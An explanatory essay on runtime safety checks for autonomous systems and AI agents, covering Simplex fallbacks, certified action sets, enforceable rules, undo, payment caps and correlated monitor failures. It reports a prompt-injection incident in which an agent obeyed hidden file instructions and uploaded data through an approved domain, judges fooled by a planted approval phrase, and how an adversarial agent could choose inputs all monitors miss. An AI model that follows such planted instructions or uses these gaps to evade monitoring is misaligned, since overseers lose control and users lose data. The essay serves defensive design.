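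Auto GCAS protects pilots who want to survive, but it cannot stop one who is determined to crash and can reach the off switch. Anyone building a similar guard for an AI agent would have to keep the switch out of the agent's reach. They would then need another way to handle false alarms, which an F-16 pilot can override.

### Fallback plans that nobody has verified

One fixed manoeuvre is enough for an F-16 above the ground, but it is much harder to find and verify a fallback for a group of aircraft that might hit one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines.)

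In their design, the fallback controller proposes a plan at every step, which begins with the main controller's command and continues with commands that should bring the system to safety. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a stop and stay there. The decision module simulates the plan, or computes all the states it could lead to if there are disturbances. The module accepts the plan only if the plan is *permanently safe*, which means that the system never enters a forbidden state, even if the last command repeats forever.

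If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and executes the first command. If the plan is unsafe, late or missing, the module executes the next command from the last plan it accepted. The system is safe whatever either controller does, as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction on the stored plan, which is permanently safe at the start. At each step the module either replaces it with another permanently safe plan or continues with the remainder, which is also permanently safe.

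A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. They show that the main controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, if the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the module accepts every safe plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s crossing a circle. When neural networks flew the aircraft on their own, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, although the networks still produced some unsafe commands. Engineers no longer have to trust the fallback, but they have to rely more on the decision module and its model of the aircraft. The researchers accept this tradeoff because conventional control theory also needs an accurate model.

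### Why checking proposals one at a time fails

These proofs assume a *sound* check, one that never approves an unsafe command. The main controller can then safely try again after a rejection. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, applies this to self-driving cars. An earlier design responded to any missed obstacle with a full stop. In the new design, the safety software sends the machine-learning software the constraint its action violated and requests another action. The verified fallback acts only if the second proposal also fails.

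However, many checks on AI-generated actions are statistical. The gate might score each action with a trained model, and its developers might know only that it approves any given unsafe action at most 5 percent of the time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this figure means little when the *generator*, the component that proposes the actions, can keep trying.

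Suppose the gate rejects each unsafe action with probability 0.95, and the generator keeps submitting unsafe actions until the gate approves one. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one of *k* unsafe actions is 1 − 0.95^*k*. This is 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50.

| Tries | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
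|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The outer columns show the extreme cases. If the gate wrongly approves either all of the unsafe actions or none of them, retrying does not raise the risk. If it never wrongly approves more than one of them, the risks from each attempt add up until they reach 100 percent. A developer who has measured only the 5 percent cannot tell which column applies.

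This can happen even if the generator has no bad intentions, because people often have a language model produce several candidates and use the first that passes a test, and planning programs routinely retry after a rejection. A stricter test helps only if the number of tries is limited. If a gate checks at most 50 proposals, keeping the risk from each to 0.1 percent keeps the total risk to 5 percent. The same 0.1 percent would be far too high for a generator that can make a million proposals.

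### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' solution is for the gate to produce a set of approved actions at each step, before it receives any proposals. The gate's developers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, the generator cannot get an unsafe action approved, no matter how many proposals it makes or how it selects them.

The gate can build such a set from information about the system's state. Suppose a sensor puts the wall 50 metres away, and engineers have shown that its error exceeds 2 metres with a probability of at most 0.1 percent. The gate then approves only actions that would be safe if the wall were 48 metres away. It checks every proposed acceleration against that same distance, so if the wall is at least that far away, every approval is correct. The probability that the gate approves any unsafe action is therefore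 at most 0.1 percent, even if the generator proposes a thousand accelerations. A new measurement adds its own risk of error, so the engineers have to count it as another step.

To state the theorem, call an action *viable* if it keeps to the safety rule and leaves the fallback able to recover. Let α_*t* be a limit on the probability that the approved set at step *t* contains a nonviable action, whatever has happened before. Let η be the design-time risk, the probability that the engineers' earlier argument about the fallback and the system fails. For a run of T steps and for every generator:

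P(violation) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T + η.

If the design-time argument holds and no approved set contains a nonviable action, then at every step the system either executes a viable action or engages the fallback in conditions where it works, so no violation can occur. A violation therefore requires the design-time argument to fail or at least one approved set to contain a nonviable action. The probability that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which gives the bound. The proof needs no assumption about how the generator chooses, because the limits α_*t* and η must hold for every generator.

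"Every generator" includes one that knows the true state of the system, sees the approved set before it chooses and coordinates its choices over time. Developers could even replace the AI model in the middle of a run without changing the bound. A worse model would only make the system use its fallback more often. Developers who update a model every few months would therefore not have to repeat the safety argument each time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer of this general kind for vehicles and drones that use large AI models.

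Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee the same limit on the probability of executing a nonviable action across all generators. Whenever an approved set contains a nonviable action, some generator will choose it, so the worst-case probability of executing one equals the probability that the set contains one. They don't extend this result to actual harm, because a nonviable action isn't guaranteed to be safe but may still be harmless.

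A runtime safety check's guarantee depends on the *no-bypass* assumption. The system must execute a proposal only if it is in the approved set and engage the fallback otherwise, and the generator must have no other way to reach the actuators. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding another way and always uses it to do harm, the risk is at least 1 percent, however good the check is.

A bypass can also be inside the gate. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the generator reports high confidence. An adversarial generator would report high confidence every time. The no-bypass assumption therefore combines coverage (every action reaches the gate) with part of independence (the agent cannot influence what the gate approves).

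In a car, engineers can trace the connections to the engine and the brakes. But an agent with an email account, a file system and a payment service has several routes to the outside world, and the theorem covers only one gate on one route. Wan and colleagues say the per-step risks would have to be worked out again for several gates on separate channels. They also prove that no gate can be both reliable and useful when a safe situation and a dangerous one give it the same observations.

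### How the bound loosens over long runs

The bound adds a risk for every step, so it gets weaker as the run gets longer. The table assumes a design-time risk of 0.1 percent.

| Steps | Risk per step: 1 in 10,000 | Risk per step: 1 in a million | Risk per step: zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | no useful bound | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | no useful bound | no useful bound | 0.1% |

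A gate that runs every 0.1 seconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour. At a risk of one in a million per decision, the bound rises by 3.6 percentage points an hour and passes 100 percent in just under 28 hours. Meeting aviation's limit of about one in a billion per hour would require a risk per decision below 3 in 100 trillion, even with no design-time risk.

Adding the risks is pessimistic, but the total risk would still grow if the errors were independent. A million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, would then give a 63 percent chance of at least one unsound set.

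Wan and colleagues avoid the sum by treating measurement and approval separately. The gate first works out a range of states that the system might be in, and then uses a fixed calculation to approve only actions that are viable in all of them. The calculation involves no chance, so it adds no risk at any step. What remains is the probability, Γ, that the true state falls outside the range at any time during the run, and the bound becomes:

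P(violation) ≤ Γ + η.

This bound has no per-step term, but Γ has to cover the entire run. Statistical methods can guarantee this for some kinds of measurement, though Wan and colleagues note that a state that changes over time requires further assumptions. If the measurements don't improve, the gate must allow for rarer errors in a longer run. It then has to account for a wider range of states, so it approves fewer actions and uses the fallback more.

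The original Simplex architecture is the special case in which the gate has exact state information, so Γ is zero and only the design-time risk η remains. In the braking example, η must include the chance that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² when the engineers assumed 5. Running the check more often does not reduce that chance.

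## Which harms by a software agent can a rule recognise and stop?

A runtime check can keep a car from hitting a wall because a computer can predict the collision from speed and distance, and a stopped car is safe. Checks on agents that work with code, accounts and messages often have neither advantage. No calculation can establish whether an email will mislead its reader, and stopping the agent after it has sent the email won't prevent the harm.

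The harms such an agent can do differ in whether a rule can state them and in whether anyone can undo them:

| | Somebody can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule can state the harm | Overwriting a file outside the permitted folder, when there is a backup | Sending a customer list to an unapproved address |
| Somebody has to judge meaning | Adding subtly faulty code that nobody has run yet | Giving misleading advice that a reader has already followed |

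Engineers can sometimes make a harm easier to recognise or stop by giving the agent tools whose effects are easier to describe, or by delaying an action until somebody has looked at it.

### Rules about facts and rules about meaning

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules: never transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day, send nothing after the user revokes its access, and never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program with a trusted clock and a record of past actions can apply the rules on transfers and revoked access exactly. The rule on personal data requires a judgement about what a text contains, which the program has to get from something fallible, such as another AI model.

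Ray proves when a gate that checks each action in advance can enforce a rule exactly, without blocking anything the rule allows. Every violation must happen at a definite point, and the gate must be able to recognise that point from what it has stored. A daily cap on transfers meets both conditions, because the violation happens at the transfer that takes the total over the cap, and the gate needs to store only a running total for each recipient.

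Rules that rely on judgements about meaning interfere more with the agent's work. In 949 test runs, a gate that relied on a small language model cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls and reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 25 to 18 percent. Such judges are also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval to descriptions of harmful tasks, the share of harmful tasks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

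Most of the recent rule systems for language-model agents define unsafe actions by facts that a program can check. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger (such as a payment), a condition (such as an amount above a threshold), and a response (such as asking the user to confirm). *AutoSpec* (2026) builds rules from a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no tests for each field of use, and allows exceptions.

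Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) also use the history of the run in *LEANGUARD*. Their policies can require an agent to read a booking before changing it, or to make a certain change only once. They write each policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove that the program that approves calls follows the policy's formal meaning. The program approves a call only if the policy permits that kind of action, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check runs without error. "Unsafe" therefore means whatever the policy denies. The proof supports the premise that the policy is enforced, but whether the policy is adequate still depends on the people who wrote it.

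The agent's tools also affect what a rule can state. A rule might forbid an agent to upload a copy of a confidential file unless it has rewritten the copy first. *Tether* (2026) can express this rule precisely when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. If the agent uses a general-purpose shell instead, each action reaches the guard as a string of text, and the rule can only approximate the intended restriction because a shell offers many ways to copy a file. Sankar and colleagues block general shell commands in one of their tests because their policy cannot determine what the commands will do.

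### What it takes to undo an action

An organisation can sometimes repair a harm that no rule anticipated. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Restoring a deleted customer list from a backup can meet all three, but a backup cannot undo the disclosure if an agent emails the list to a stranger.

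Restoring a backup can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases in which somebody else changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the whole file removed both the agent's edit and the other person's later work. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use, 333 of them as read-only. Of the other 203, they judged that 31 allow exact restoration, and they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes disclosure to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and the original counts may overstate how reversible the tools' effects are. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI system's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

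A staged commit avoids the need to restore anything. The agent works on a copy of the program or database, and a separate process applies the changes only after they pass a check. Until then, anyone can undo the work by discarding the copy. *Parallax* (2026) describes a related design that takes a snapshot before each destructive action, such as deleting a file. *Parallax* acknowledges that emails and calls to other companies' services may remain irreversible, and recommends human approval for those.

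If nobody can reverse an action, another action may compensate for it. The *saga pattern*, which database engineers proposed in 1987, divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating step. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot find a rental car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS, that bring compensation and undo steps to language-model agents. The result of compensating may differ from the starting point, for example by a cancellation fee, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much difference is acceptable.

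*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context from the changes it has made in the world, because the two need different kinds of rollback. If engineers reset an agent to a point before it made a payment, the money doesn't come back, and the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

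Refusing an action can leave a task half finished, which is the problem behind the recovery premise. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a plan in advance so that the agent has an approved way to continue after a refusal. This resembles the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, but an aircraft's plan has to end in a safe state, and there may be no safe state for a half-finished booking.

### Caps and delays in place of a stopped car

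Payments have a fairly good substitute for a stopped car. Suppose a company lets an agent request payments from an account that holds £200,000. The payment service, which the agent cannot alter, applies two rules:

- The agent's requests in any 24 hours may not total more than £1,000.
- The service holds each payment for two days, during which staff can cancel it.

Suppose the agent starts requesting fraudulent payments, and staff notice after L days and cancel everything on hold. Only the payments it requested more than two days earlier are lost, so the loss is at most £1,000 × (L − 2), with L − 2 rounded up to a whole number, and nothing if staff notice within two days.

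| Staff notice after | Cap only | Hold only | Cap and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| 3 days | £3,000 | £200,000 | £1,000 |
| 5 days | £5,000 | £200,000 | £3,000 |
| 10 days | £10,000 | £200,000 | £8,000 |

Like the braking rule, this limit works regardless of why the agent went wrong, but somebody has to notice the problem. Otherwise, the agent can empty the account in about 200 days.

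The service also has to count each payment when the agent requests it. If it counted only completed payments, the agent could request £1,000 two hundred times in the first two days, before any of them completed. Sankar and colleagues' system avoids this by recording each approved action before it runs and continuing to count it against the quota if its outcome is unknown. The cap must also apply to the total across all recipients, because a separate £1,000 cap for each would let the agent pay £1,000 to each of 200 recipients.

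Holding an action can enforce some rules that an immediate decision cannot. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that must release or refuse each payment immediately might release one that nobody ever confirms, or refuse one that somebody would have confirmed. A service avoids both mistakes by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives.

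Holding a payment is safe only if the payment can wait. Most invoices can wait, but a company that holds wages due today harms its staff. Someone therefore has to identify the urgent payments in advance and find another safeguard for them.

### Why a guard needs its own view of the world

The cap works because the payment service has its own accurate record of the agent's requests. A guard on a self-driving car seldom has such a record. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the car's AI into a perception system, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action system, which uses the model to decide what to do. They compare seven architectures. An *action guard* checks the AI's planned actions, while a *backup guard* senses danger and responds to it using conventional engineering, with no AI.

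| | What the action guard relies on | Backup guard? | Is the system assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No action guard | No | No |
| 2 | No action guard | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The main AI's model of the surroundings | No | No |
| 4 | The main AI's model of the surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A separate model from a different AI | No | No |
| 6 | One model built by several different AI systems | No | Weakly |
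| 7 | One model built by several different AI systems | Yes | Yes |

Architecture 3 can fail even if engineers have proved that the guard rejects any path that crosses an object in the model. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the model doesn't include her, and the guard can approve a path that hits her. The proof is still correct, but nobody has established that the model is accurate.

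Detecting an object is also not enough to prevent harm. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path.

Every assured architecture in the table has a backup guard. An action guard intervenes earlier and less abruptly, so the backup has to act less often. Bloomfield and Rushby add an eighth architecture with several backup guards, each suited to particular driving conditions, but they doubt that simple backups can recognise every hazard on a road without too many false alarms.

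Guarding software agents is often easier, because a database can be both the guard's source of information and what it protects. Sankar and colleagues' system checks whether a customer owns a booking by reading the company's records and ignoring what the agent reports. If an attacker plants a note saying that the customer has already agreed to a purchase, the system does not count the note as evidence.

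Guards that rely on the agent's log are more vulnerable. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a check on where the details of an action came from. A single planted line defeated the check in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They closed this gap by accepting a detail only if it came from the lookup that was supposed to supply it.

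Some facts have no reliable record. For example, a customer may agree to a change in the middle of a long conversation, and a program needs something like AI to interpret the reply. That puts the guard back in architecture 3. Sankar and colleagues exclude this interpretation from their guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task to make a guard feasible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. For an agent, this might mean a separate screen with a button that the customer presses to agree.

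### When two situations look the same

Even trustworthy information may not be enough for the gate to decide correctly. Suppose a supplier's email account sends new bank details for an unpaid invoice. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have taken over the email account. The gate should approve payment to the new bank account in the first case and refuse it in the second, but the email is identical in both and the gate has no other information.

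Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every gate in this position, in terms of three quantities:

- α is the *setwise risk*: the probability, in the dangerous situation, that the set of approved actions contains an unsafe one.
- β is the loss of usefulness: the probability, in the safe situation, that the gate fails to approve the useful action.
- δ measures how distinguishable the situations are. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event the gate can observe, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

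The theorem is:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the email is genuine, the gate approves the payment with probability 1 − β. Replacing the supplier with a thief changes that probability by at most δ, so the gate approves payment to the thief with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Approving that payment is unsafe, so α is at least 1 − β − δ.

When the emails are identical, δ is 0, so a gate that approves 90 percent of the genuine payments also approves at least 90 percent of the fraudulent ones. It can avoid all the fraud only by refusing every payment of this kind. A more intelligent gate would do no better, because nothing in the email distinguishes the two cases.

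More evidence does help. Suppose staff phone the supplier on a number they already had, and the call confirms 98 percent of genuine changes and, by mistake, 3 percent of fraudulent ones. Then δ is 0.95, and a gate that follows the result of the call has α = 0.03 and β = 0.02. Since α + β + δ = 1, no gate using the same evidence can have a lower α + β.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe when the evidence is insufficient. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by letting only finance staff change bank details, through a separate system. The gate can approve only actions that are safe in both situations, such as recording the invoice without paying it. It can also hand over to a fallback that engineers have already assured. All three make the agent less useful when the email is genuine.

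### How the rule systems perform

Recent papers report that, in tests, rule systems greatly reduced the violations their rules describe. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written company policies into rules, and an ordinary program to check the rules for defects. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four checks for an agent that changes bookings at a simulated airline.

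| Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke policy (Yu and colleagues) | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail changes that broke policy (Yu and colleagues) | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline tasks completed (Reddy and colleagues) | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded (Sankar and colleagues) | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in the same test (Sankar and colleagues) | 53.1% | 12.5% |

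Rules can make an agent more useful as well as safer. In 78 percent of the agent's failures in Reddy and colleagues' test, it left the database in the wrong state but no tool reported an error. When a rule refused an action, the agent had a reason to try something else. Nearly all the improvement came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it intervened, while another check was right only 5 percent of the time.

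The last two rows of the table show what happens when rules are too strict. Sankar and colleagues did not let their agents change anything. In telecom, where ordinary tasks seldom need changes, agents completed 75 percent of tasks with or without the rules, and the rules cut the attack success rate from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. But in travel, finance and law, tasks that required changes failed.

In another test, on customer service, their policies did allow some changes. Agents without a guard made at least 33 changes that the policy forbade, while guarded agents made none and completed about as many tasks. The guarded agents' result follows from the design, since the policy defines what is forbidden. When an AI judge compared the runs with the full written policy, it still flagged 6.5 percent of the guarded runs, against 9.7 percent of those without a guard. Some of these flags were the judge's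 mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the formal policy left out.

General-purpose rules do worse. Kekatos and colleagues applied five of them to recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of ordinary runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2 percent of ordinary runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule requiring prior approval for payments flagged every payment.

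Rules contain mistakes too. In Yu and colleagues' project, the language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the tools for authenticating the user, so no conversation could proceed. Their checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline. The guard can also crash. Reddy and colleagues' system allows the action if a check crashes, while Sankar and colleagues' refuses it. Refusal is necessary for a containment argument, because otherwise an agent could get past the guard by finding an input that crashes it.

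The agents in these tests were weaker than today's best models, and most were much weaker. The results are good evidence that rules stop careless agents and simple attacks, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can search for gaps in the rules.

### Harm through permitted actions

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a network rule was applied correctly and data still leaked. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet domains. The list had to include Anthropic's own programming interface because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed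 the upload because its destination was on the approved list.

Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It concluded that approving a domain lets the agent use every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to anybody's account. The adequacy premise had failed because the rule restricted which company received the data, while the harm depended on which of that company's customers received it.

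Anthropic could not have fixed this on its servers alone, because they could not distinguish Cowork's requests from any other program's. In the terms of Wan and colleagues' theorem, δ was close to zero. Anthropic added a second check inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. This check can distinguish a request made with an attacker's key from a legitimate one. But the fix is specific to this service, and each approved domain needs a similar analysis of what people can do there.

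Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in their banking tests. Their rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attacks, but in 8 of them the agent sent one of the user's existing payees the payment that the attacker had asked for.

Permitted actions can also add up to a large loss. Suppose each copy of a customer-service agent may give refunds of up to £20 and handles 50 a day. A copy that grants every refund wrongly loses up to £1,000 a day. If a company runs 1,000 copies with the same flaw, it can lose £1 million a day without any copy breaking a rule. A cap on total refunds across all copies would limit the loss, because every refund comes out of the company's accounts. But if the copies all leave out an important safety warning when they answer customers, there is no running total of the harm for a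 rule to cap.

The harm may also come later, when somebody acts on what the agent produced. Sankar and colleagues' rules cannot stop an attack that works through the agent's reply, because they check only tool calls. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 30.2 percent of guarded runs and 41.0 percent of unguarded runs. In medical tasks, some attacks that made the agent ignore a patient's allergies still succeeded.

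Advice is easier to check if it has a fixed form. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI advice for industrial plants. A model might correctly diagnose a cooling failure in a chemical reactor but recommend a step that breaks procedure or relies on a faulty sensor. Misra and colleagues therefore require a structured record of each recommended action and its evidence, and check the action separately from the diagnosis. They count "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid recommendations, so a model can give a safe answer when it is unsure. But the check covers only the plant and procedures that engineers have encoded, and an operator could still follow advice that the model gave in conversation.

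Programs and designs can be easier still. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if an independent, verified tool can check a plan or a piece of code, it does not matter how the AI produced it. This could move some faulty code into the top row of the table, among the harms a rule can state, but only to the extent that somebody has specified what the code should do. A payroll program could pass tests that every salary is correct and still copy the salaries into a public log, unless somebody thought to test for that.

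## How much protection do several different monitors add?

No single rule or AI judge catches every harmful action, so one remedy is to add another monitor. Suppose two monitors check each action, either can block it, and each misses one harmful action in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss one harmful action in 100 million. Measuring a rate that low directly would take hundreds of millions of tests, so multiplying the two miss rates seems to establish a lot of safety with little testing.

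Two monitors' failures are *independent* if learning that one missed an action does not change the probability that the other missed it. Monitors' failures are seldom independent. A fraudulent payment that got past one monitor was probably better disguised than most, so the other is more likely to miss it as well. If the second monitor misses a tenth of whatever gets past the first, both miss one harmful action in 100,000, a thousand times the rate obtained by multiplication.

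### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers argued about this multiplication in the 1980s because of a method called *N-version programming*. Several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Supporters hoped that voting would make the result highly reliable even if nobody had tested the versions thoroughly, and someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

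*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million further inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

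The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' mathematics and found nothing wrong with the specification. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been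 hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, written without strict development rules and tested too little. In their own experiment, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance testing were identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input through different faults, so counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Their critics had not published the failure rates needed to test whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later collected such data from 20 other programs and also found that the failures were not independent.

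Voting still helped. The average three-version system in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on about 40 inputs in a million, roughly 17 times fewer than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed on about one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should count on the method for extremely low failure rates, though they did not conclude that nobody should use it.

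### Why separate development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate. The same argument applies to monitors. A *demand* is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act, such as a harmful action that a monitor should block. The *difficulty* of a demand *x*, written θ(*x*), is the proportion of monitors that would miss it, out of all those that developers might build for the job.

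Two separately developed monitors are like two random picks from that population, so the probability that both miss *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the demands that might arrive gives:

P(one monitor misses) = E[θ]

P(both monitors miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the probability that both monitors would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. Since a variance cannot be negative, separately developed monitors fail together at least as often, on average, as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every demand is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

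When the same conditions affect two coins, both can land tails more often than their separate rates suggest, even if neither coin affects the other. If each lands tails 40 percent of the time under one set of conditions and 60 percent under another, equally common set, each lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected if their results were unrelated.

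The effect is much larger when a few demands are very difficult. Suppose 1 percent of demands defeat each monitor half the time, and the rest defeat it one time in 10,000:

- A single monitor misses 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.51 percent of demands.
- Independence predicts that two monitors both miss 0.0051², or about 0.0026 percent.
- In fact they both miss 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.25 percent, nearly a hundred times as many.

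Nearly all the joint failures come from the difficult 1 percent. Eckhardt and Lee assume that demands arrive at random, so difficult ones do limited damage because they are rare. That assumption may be reasonable for radar echoes, but an agent that wants to get past the monitors can choose a difficult demand every time, and two monitors will then both miss 25 percent of its demands.

| Number of monitors | Independence predicts that all miss | Demands arrive at random | Agent chooses difficult demands |
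|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 196 | 1 in 196 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 290 billion | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 32 |

Even the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent knows which kinds of demand are difficult but not how the installed monitors respond to each one. If the agent can find a particular action that all the monitors miss, and they always respond to it the same way, it can repeat that action and succeed every time.

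The table also assumes that any one monitor can block an action. If blocking requires a majority vote, several monitors can be worse than one. For example, if 60 percent of possible monitors would miss a particular harmful action, one monitor misses it 60 percent of the time, a majority of three misses it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of five misses it 68 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee show that when most possible versions of a program would fail on an input, a majority vote becomes more likely to be wrong as the number of versions grows.

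### Monitors with different blind spots

Developers can do better by building the monitors in different ways. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a more general formula, due to Littlewood and Miller, in which monitors A and B each have their own difficulty function:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both monitors. If the demands that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts.

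Suppose each monitor again misses half of a difficult 1 percent, but the demands that are difficult for A are all easy for B, and vice versa. About one demand in a million now gets past both monitors. If an agent chooses demands that are difficult for A, A misses half of them and B misses one in 10,000, so the agent succeeds once in 20,000 attempts. Giving the second monitor different blind spots helps far more here than adding three more monitors with the same blind spots.

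Nuclear engineers try to keep protection channels from failing together by having them measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. For an agent, one monitor might read its messages while another compares the company's accounts before and after each action. A persuasive message could mislead the first without changing the bank balance the second reads. But it is hard to show that no action would defeat both, because that requires knowing what each one fails to detect.

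### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. It arose from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two channels that can each shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so no one could plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its developers only had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel does much less and uses hard-wired circuits instead of software. It is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

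Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail in the critical way, however long it operates. They allow for uncertainty about whether a channel is perfect. Let *p*_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that channel B is imperfect.

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst assumption about the other case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so:

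P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Multiplication works here because whether B has a fault is settled before the demand arrives. Learning that B has a fault therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a random demand. Difficult demands don't invalidate the calculation, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

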